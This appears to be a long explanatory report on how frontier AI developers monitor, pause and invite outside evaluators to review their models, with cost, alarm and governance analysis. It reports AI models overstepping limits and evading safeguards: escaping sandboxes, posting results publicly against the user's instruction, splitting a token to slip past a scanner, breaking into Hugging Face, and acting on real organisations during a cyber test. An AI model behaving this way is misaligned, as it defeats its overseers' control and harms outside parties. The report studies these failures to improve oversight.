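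During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think anyone can yet train a model to be reliably harmless. Frontier models train without an internet connection, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out. Research also involves setups larger than any customer would use, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

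OpenAI considers staff use a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing staff to use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. OpenAI continues to monitor everything the model does, looking especially for confidential data leaving the company.

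Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts raised while staff used the model. Using these alerts is clearly better than starting the review from nothing, because weeks of real work may reveal behavior that tests don't. After release, investigators and AI agents look for misuse across customers' accounts.

OpenAI wants developers to produce documentation before they continue a training run, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument about risk in which every claim rests on stated evidence. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. If a network filter fails, readers of a good safety case can see at once which claims depended on it, but a list of test scores wouldn't show them this. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its published guidelines are an early step toward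 them. It concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complications.

The reviews decide whether a model moves forward, and OpenAI has also moved one back. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some of its staff. In one test, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the exercise said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and posted the results on GitHub. On another occasion, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token in two and reassembled the pieces where the scanner wouldn't detect them.

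OpenAI's earlier tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused staff access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

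This is continuous evaluation in the full sense, because a bad result led the company to reconsider a decision it had already made. But OpenAI ran every part of it, and the replay showed only that the safeguards worked on failures OpenAI already knew about. On 20 July, the company reported no serious circumvention since restoring access. The same day, it worked out that models in a separate test environment had broken into Hugging Face. Good monitoring of staff use did not affect what happened there.

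### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's monitoring had improved by September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a flaw in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the flaw to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported.

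OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, it added blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set that condition and judged for itself when it was met. It expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

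A few hours is far better than the seven weeks that passed in the summer between the first warning signs and the end of the tests. But more frequent tests would hardly have helped in September, because even instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes out of nearly three hours. A working shutdown would have saved most of the rest. The company had in effect relied on the validity condition that the automatic stop worked, and didn't find out otherwise until it needed the stop.

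OpenAI now has a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down, the frontier models stop too. A company should still test such a system regularly, as buildings do with fire drills.

### How long a change waits

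If changes arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews, or about 183 days for yearly reviews and 46 for quarterly ones. The longest wait is the full interval, and a developer that knows the schedule can get that delay by making an awkward change the day after the reviewers leave. An event-triggered review prevents this if somebody reports the event.

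Nightly tests cut the wait to a day or so, but they also produce false alarms. If a company runs 50 independent tests every day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it can expect about 183 false alarms a year (50 × 365 × 0.01), with at least one on about two days in five.

The company can set a higher threshold, so that only a more extreme result raises an alarm, or require confirmation, so that a second, separate test must also come out badly. In the table, a real problem has a 90 percent chance of setting off the ordinary test each day. All the figures in the table are invented.

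| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a real problem each day | Average number of daily tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad result | 183 | 90% | 1.1 |
| One bad result, higher threshold | 18 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Bad result plus confirmation | 2 | 81% | 1.2 |

Confirmation looks best here because it removes 99 percent of the false alarms and adds only a few hours to the average wait. This works because the tests run every day, so a real problem missed on Monday will probably set off an alarm on Tuesday. A single review before release has no later test to catch what it misses, so a company that reruns only its bad results just before a launch is taking a much bigger risk.

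The figure of two false alarms assumes that the two tests fail independently. If a broken scoring script caused the first false alarm, running the same script again will repeat it. The confirming test should therefore use different questions and, where possible, a different scoring method.

The company should act on some events before confirming them. If a model that should be offline reaches the internet, the company should stop the model first and check afterwards, because a false alarm only interrupts a job, while a missed one could lead to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Slow changes, such as a small rise in a biology score, can wait a day for a second test.

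Testing can also come before a change. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the pseudonymous researcher annawang (2026) proposes that staff use a new model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after the developer files the model's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint would let the auditor check that the model in use is the one the company tested. A fixed wait would also remove the temptation to cut tests short, although 90 days would leave staff almost a full generation behind the company's newest model. The rule wouldn't have prevented either of OpenAI's escapes, because the July break-in happened during a test and the September escape during training, and the rule allows both training and safety tests during the wait.

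### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, a familiar problem with hospital monitors. Under the simplest rule in the table, a company with four real problems a year would get about 187 alarms, of which only one in 47 would be real. With confirmation, about seven in ten alarms would be real, so engineers would have good reason to look at each one.

Fewer alarms help only if the right person answers them. The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm looks false. The user knows the task best but also wants the result and has been waiting for it, which creates a smaller version of the conflict of interest over releases. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts in training and testing is better because staff have to pause the activity by default. OpenAI made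 the first version of the session monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. That is reasonable, but the company should also count how many real problems each adjustment would have missed, since user complaints will only push it toward fewer interruptions.

### Models trained towards known tests

When a company runs the same test every night, developers may train a model on the questions by accident, or adjust it until the score looks good. The risk score can then fall even though the model is just as dangerous. A model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do.

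One defence is to withhold some questions from routine tests. Our developer could use 200 of its 300 biology questions for those tests and let an outside evaluator hold the other 100 for full reassessments. If the model scores 41 on the familiar questions and 58 on the withheld ones, it has probably learned the test. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They suggest that auditors plant recognisable markers among the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them.

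Training a model on its past failures can make it safer. OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. The danger is in using the same test both to improve the model and to prove that it is safe. A developer can avoid this by training the model on old incidents and testing it on new ones.

### Cost

Continuous evaluation takes computing power and staff time, and pauses are expensive too. OpenAI's September pause held up its most capable models for 11 days while competitors could carry on. If a full assessment cost $5.5 million in fees and delay, as in the earlier example, repeating it after each of 30 changes in a year would cost a company $165 million.

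Hardly anyone proposes that. Suppose each of the 30 changes gets a lighter test that costs $50,000, and three of those tests lead to a full assessment. The total is then $18 million, about a ninth as much. The saving depends on the lighter tests catching the changes that matter, so the company should occasionally run a full assessment after a randomly chosen change that passed, to see what the lighter test missed. One such check a year would bring the total to $23.5 million.

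A large developer can easily afford continuous evaluation, but a smaller one might not. Its costs should be lower if its models are well below the danger thresholds, because a wide safety margin allows less frequent and cheaper tests. A small company with a model close to a threshold can't justify the same savings, because the harm from a severe failure doesn't depend on the developer's size.

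## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Developers run most of the checks in continuous evaluation themselves, so they face the same conflict of interest at every alert and retest as they do over a release. Embedded assessment brings outsiders into that work. The developer gives independent evaluators roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has, and they usually work in its offices. If they stay, they can follow a model from training through use by staff and later updates.

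### What evaluators can see from inside

A remote evaluator usually gets access to a nearly finished model. With that access they can rerun our developer's biology test and confirm the score of 57, but they can't find out who reads the alerts when staff leave the model working overnight, or whether the people who wrote the test think it is any good.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to harm that could occur long before release, for instance if a misaligned model ran unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether the monitors cover everything it does, or how staff respond to an alarming result. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded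 evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument.

Some evidence is visible only during training, so outsiders who test only the final model can't see it. Charnock and colleagues describe how signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear before it ends. During one stage of training for OpenAI's 2025 model o3, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent.

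If a developer built a replica of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, the outsiders would have trouble checking that it matched the original, and it would go out of date whenever the company gave its models new tools or permissions. The replica would also leave out the staff, who know things that nobody wrote down. They might have mentioned the clerk's odd bill over lunch to an evaluator who worked in the building.

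Working on site can also be safer for the company. Deep remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weak, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model. On site, the company can provide the laptops, log what the evaluators do and keep the most sensitive material in one room.

### The first two cases

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR, one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The exercise exposed several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within a day. The visit was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic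 had declined to fix anything.

The second case followed the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the company's investigation and repairs were adequate.

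The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and read agents' reasoning that OpenAI has never published in full. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider with access only to the finished model could hardly have established this.

The evaluators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. The three of them had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

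The visit was supposed to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a much simpler rule. The extra visits led the investigators to expand and revise their report significantly. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have based their conclusions on a small sample that the company had selected.

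Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report is 37. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

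METR's investigators write in a footnote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour is to their credit. Still, the footnote shows that an evaluator who takes no fee can have a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

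### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues used these two cases and inspections in other industries to work out what a developer and its evaluators need to agree on before an evaluation starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three as a minimum |
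| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee in a comparable job |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
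| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious findings? | No set procedure; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; government | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time government |

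The minimum scope covers the risks from a company's use of its own models. Evaluators would check whether monitors catch harmful behaviour, whether alerts reach someone in time to act, and whether agents can access computers and data they don't need. Those access restrictions have to hold if the monitoring fails. Work on alignment would include testing copies of a model saved during training and asking the company's researchers whether today's methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. The March pilot covered only part of the monitoring, and nobody is known to have tried an embedded assessment of the security controls. Judging alignment methods takes people about as skilled as the company's senior researchers, and such people are hard to find outside the company.

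Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents together because each can reveal gaps in the others. An evaluator might use an incident log to choose which monitor to test, find that the results contradict the log, and ask the engineer who runs the monitor why. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any relevant request unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

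A fixed visit is easy to plan, but it ends on the agreed day even if the evaluators have just found something odd. An open-ended visit avoids this, though the company and the evaluators may disagree about when they have seen enough. Both kinds of visit leave a gap before the next one, during which the company may change its models and safeguards. This gap is the main argument for keeping evaluators there continuously. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits, with extra ones after serious events, as a temporary substitute where there are too few evaluators or the kind of assessment is still being tried out.

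If the company chooses when to invite evaluators, it may invite them mostly when it expects good news. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced checks, which are normal in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, let evaluators see an ordinary day. Charnock and colleagues consider such checks hard to organise because visitors need vetting, equipment and supervision. A permanent team inside the company already has all three, so surprise checks should be much easier to organise.

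The terms should include a "safe harbor", a promise by the company not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope. They should also preserve the evaluators' right to blow the whistle and set out how evaluators can ask for more access, since nobody can predict everything an investigation will need.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control over the quarterly reports. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a response listing the recommendations it accepts, its plan for carrying them out and its reasons for declining the rest. Some agreements might instead contain an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant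 company to take part, but it would also let the company block the reports the public most needs.

The evaluators would first take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, evaluators could take the worst cases to a government body if everyone inside the company had failed to deal with them. Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a finding must be to go up a level. Without an agreed threshold, people who want to keep a problem quiet can always say it isn't serious enough to escalate.

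### Promises and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei said their job is to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a similar pledge. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in favour. Musk separately proposed that rival developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise to run these tests, but they would also benefit if a competitor's release were delayed.

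Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and office space, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

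These terms are much better than those at OpenAI in the summer. Going from one person for three weeks to six people with no announced end date is also a large increase, although six people can still see only a small part of what a frontier developer does.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This matters for accountability because a risk owner could otherwise use the evaluators' lack of objection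 as an excuse.

OpenAI began a narrower pilot in November, when it signed agreements with four outside groups. No comparable arrangement at Google, Microsoft or xAI appears to be public. The White House commitment that several developers signed in September calls for an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't require anyone to work inside the company.

A law could close that gap. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation. Companies that have already made the promise have a commercial reason to want their competitors bound by it, but that doesn't make it a worse idea.

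### The Forum's minimum conditions

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter setting out what would make such arrangements credible. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings, and they keep full editorial control.
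2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access, terms and findings. They can talk to the board promptly and without a filter, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as privacy and security.
4. The company can't retaliate through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive an unflattering report.
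5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some signatories work for organisations that might be hired as evaluators, including METR and SecureBio. These organisations would gain from more demand for embedded assessment, but the conditions would also restrict them, since the first condition would rule out some profitable clients.

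The two METR engagements earlier in 2026 fell well short of this list. Anthropic's October terms come close to meeting it on publication and access, and its use of METR, SecureBio and Accenture partly meets the second condition. The Accenture partnership is harder to reconcile with the first, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Whether that counts as significant business with Anthropic depends on how much of it involves Anthropic's models. Neither company has a public rule that lets evaluators report directly to the board at any time, and without one an executive can soften a bad finding before the directors hear it.

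Access alone isn't enough either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. The Forum calls embedded evaluation a complement to other outside scrutiny. University researchers who test a public chatbot have far less access than METR, but they don't need a company's invitation.

### Inspectors who live with their subject

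Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest institutions. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places examiners in banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Charnock and colleagues use these examples to show that companies can operate with outsiders permanently on site, even where secrecy and security matter a great deal.

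The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on authority. A bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their report, and the examiners work for an agency that can order changes. An AI developer's evaluators are there only with the company's permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and has no power there that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point is true of any voluntary arrangement, even one with a larger evaluator that has no social ties to the company. Evaluators can still be useful without such power. Anthropic fixed a weakness within a day of hearing about it from someone who couldn't force it to. But that weakness was presumably easy to fix, and a finding that would delay a major model would be a much harder test of the company's willingness to act.

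Even inspectors with legal powers miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor, although federal inspectors had been stationed there for years. Inspectors can also find a problem without getting it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers of AI can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody also has a duty to correct what they find.

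### What developers and critics worry about

Trade secrets are the developers' most obvious concern. An evaluator working inside the company will overhear conversations and pick up the informal know-how that makes one company's models better than another's. The company can control evaluators' devices and notes, and can bar them from joining a competitor for a period after they leave. Senior bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strict rules may be less of a risk than an ordinary engineer, who may be free to leave for a rival at any time.

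Lawyers worry that a court will demand to see an outside evaluator's findings. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report from the security consultant that had investigated. An evaluation agreement can require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand and ask the court for confidential treatment, but it can't stop the court from obtaining the findings. A useful assessment has to be able to produce embarrassing findings, and Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept the risk of disclosure.

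The host company has to vet the evaluators, answer their questions and assign someone to coordinate the work, much as it would for new employees, but this probably takes only a modest amount of staff time. It can also reuse some of the resulting evidence in its reports to California on internal risks. The arrangement is a bigger problem for the evaluators, because six people working at Anthropic aren't testing other developers' models. A few permanent teams could absorb much of the field's experienced staff, and developers without such a team might then get less scrutiny than before.

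Closeness to staff is a harder problem, since the arrangement depends on it. Evaluators learn more if staff like and trust them, but people find it difficult to write harshly about colleagues they eat lunch with. SE Gyges notes that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, as the nuclear regulator does, but every replacement would need months to learn the company's systems, and there are few people to choose from. It is more practical to have the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings. These reviewers haven't formed the same ties with staff, although they still have to consider whether the company will invite their organisation back.

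A company that volunteers for embedded assessment exposes itself to bad publicity and lawsuits, while one that refuses appears to have no faults because nobody has checked. Customers and investors comparing the published reports might prefer the company that refused. Voluntary assessment can still help a developer recruit staff who care about safety, and it may prevent an expensive incident. But the more honest the reports are, the greater the disadvantage of volunteering, which is a strong argument for making embedded assessment compulsory for every frontier developer at once.

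### When the company disputes a finding

Suppose our developer hosts a permanent outside team under a contract that lets the developer redact any non-public information. In the second month, an evaluator discovers that a serious alert raised by the monitoring software on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday. The evaluator reports this as a serious fault. The head of research, who owns the risk, replies that the company's models have never done anything dangerous over a weekend, and wants the passage removed from the quarterly report.

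The company can easily check whether alerts really wait that long by sending a harmless test alert one Friday, without telling the staff on duty, and timing the response.

Someone has to judge whether the delay is serious. A clean record is weak evidence that it isn't, because OpenAI's agents needed only a few days in July to get back onto the internet and break into another company. The head of research shouldn't make the final decision, because the fault is in the part of the company they run. The senior employee responsible for safety should hear both sides and decide in writing. The question should go to the board if that person agrees with the evaluator and the head of research still refuses to act, or if the evaluator thinks the decision is plainly wrong.

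The head of research has a better argument about publication. An attacker could use the knowledge that nobody is watching at weekends, so the company may reasonably keep that detail out of the published report until it has arranged weekend cover. A firm publication date would stop the delay from becoming permanent. But the argument doesn't justify removing the finding that the company responds too slowly to serious alerts, or keeping anything from the board, which needs the full report and the head of research's reply.

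Under this contract, however, the company could remove much more, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. In one real case, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

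Knowing roughly how much is missing from that assessment is far better than not knowing, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. The redaction right was also broader than the categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, so those terms may not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic.

Our evaluator could use the same right to disclose redactions. The report might state that the team found a serious fault in how the company handles alerts, and that the company disagrees and has removed the supporting evidence. A journalist or regulator would then know what to ask about. With an exit clause in the contract, they might learn only that an assessment had taken place.

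If the board sides with the head of research, the evaluator has few options left. No government body is due to receive the report unless the contract or a law names one. California's whistleblower protection covers certain employees of the developer, and probably not someone employed by an outside nonprofit. The evaluator could leave in protest and say why, but would then no longer be able to monitor the fault, and the organisation might lose its access to the next model. An executive has little reason to refuse safeguards in the first week, before anyone has found anything, so it is much easier to agree then that the board sees every report in full, that redactions expire and that a named official receives any serious finding the company won't fix.

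## Whether outside review changes what companies do

Good contract terms help evaluators find and report problems. The model becomes safer only if the company then takes action it would not otherwise have taken. There is much less evidence about whether companies do this than about what evaluators find.

### From a finding to a safer model

Suppose an outside evaluator gets 62 on our developer's biology test, where the company's staff got 57. Four things have to happen before the review counts as a success:

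1. The finding is new. If the company's own testers had already seen a 62, the review added at most some pressure.
2. The company acts, for example by adding a filter or delaying the launch.
3. The action works, including against people who word their requests in ways the evaluator didn't try.
4. Outsiders can verify that it worked.

Most public evidence concerns the first two steps, because publishing findings is the evaluators' job and companies like to announce repairs. To establish the third step, someone has to attack the repaired model again and risk showing that a problem the company declared solved is still there. The evaluator's access has often ended by then, so the fourth step fails too.

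It can be hard to tell whether outside review changed a company's decision. In May 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model to customers or its own staff, because the model schemed and deceived so readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version instead. But it wrote in the system card that its own staff had seen much the same problems, so it might have held back the early version without Apollo's advice.

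### What happened after 179 warnings

The largest attempt to measure how companies respond is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that tests had shown a possible hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and that developers treat that kind of hazard as serious in their own safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

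For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 percent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

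Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings counted as having no response. A developer counts as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Developers have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement may show attackers where to look and reveal to plaintiffs what the company knew. If companies secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, they acted on 57 percent of the significant findings rather than 14 percent. Public documents can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

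The sample may also be missing the most embarrassing findings, because it contains only published reports and some contracts let the developer veto publication. The 25 documented responses don't show that the fixes worked, or that the company would otherwise have left the problem alone.

Casper and colleagues cautiously conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways others can attribute and verify. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggest borrowing those industries' formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. Even a light version would help outsiders interpret a developer's silence, such as a rule that it must answer every serious finding within, say, 60 days by describing its fix or explaining why it won't make one.

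### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can also review a company's argument about risk rather than test its models. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, noted that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

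Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. If a model misbehaved only in particular situations, the company argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

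The three reviewers based their review solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and called the exercise "relatively lightweight". They began before Anthropic announced employee-like access for its embedded team. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions.

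The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

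A reviewer can agree with a company that risk is low but reject the company's argument for why. The disagreement matters as models become more capable. If the risk from Anthropic's models was low because its safeguards were strong, the finding might have held for the next model, but if it was low because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, each more capable model weakens the finding. A board that read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss this distinction.

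METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the conclusion of its February 2026 report on AI-automated research, which was that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

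Anthropic responded to the first two of these reviews by revising its reports. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report as it stood on 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. METR (2026) expected similar changes to the report on automated research. A better argument is useful because the chief executive relies on it when deciding what to develop and release, but Anthropic can correct a document without making any model safer. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the October review, so it is unclear whether it has strengthened the monitoring that the reviewers doubted.

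### Tests that led to repairs

In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI, the US government's AI institute, access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI later reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers couldn't use. CAISI combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent and took over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A fix like this is relatively easy to check, because a tester can repeat the attack and see whether it still works.

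Bad tendencies in a model are harder to repair. Britain's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual protections against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI made the incident public on 4 August 2026. The institute used to allow internet access in such tests as standard practice, but has since stopped.

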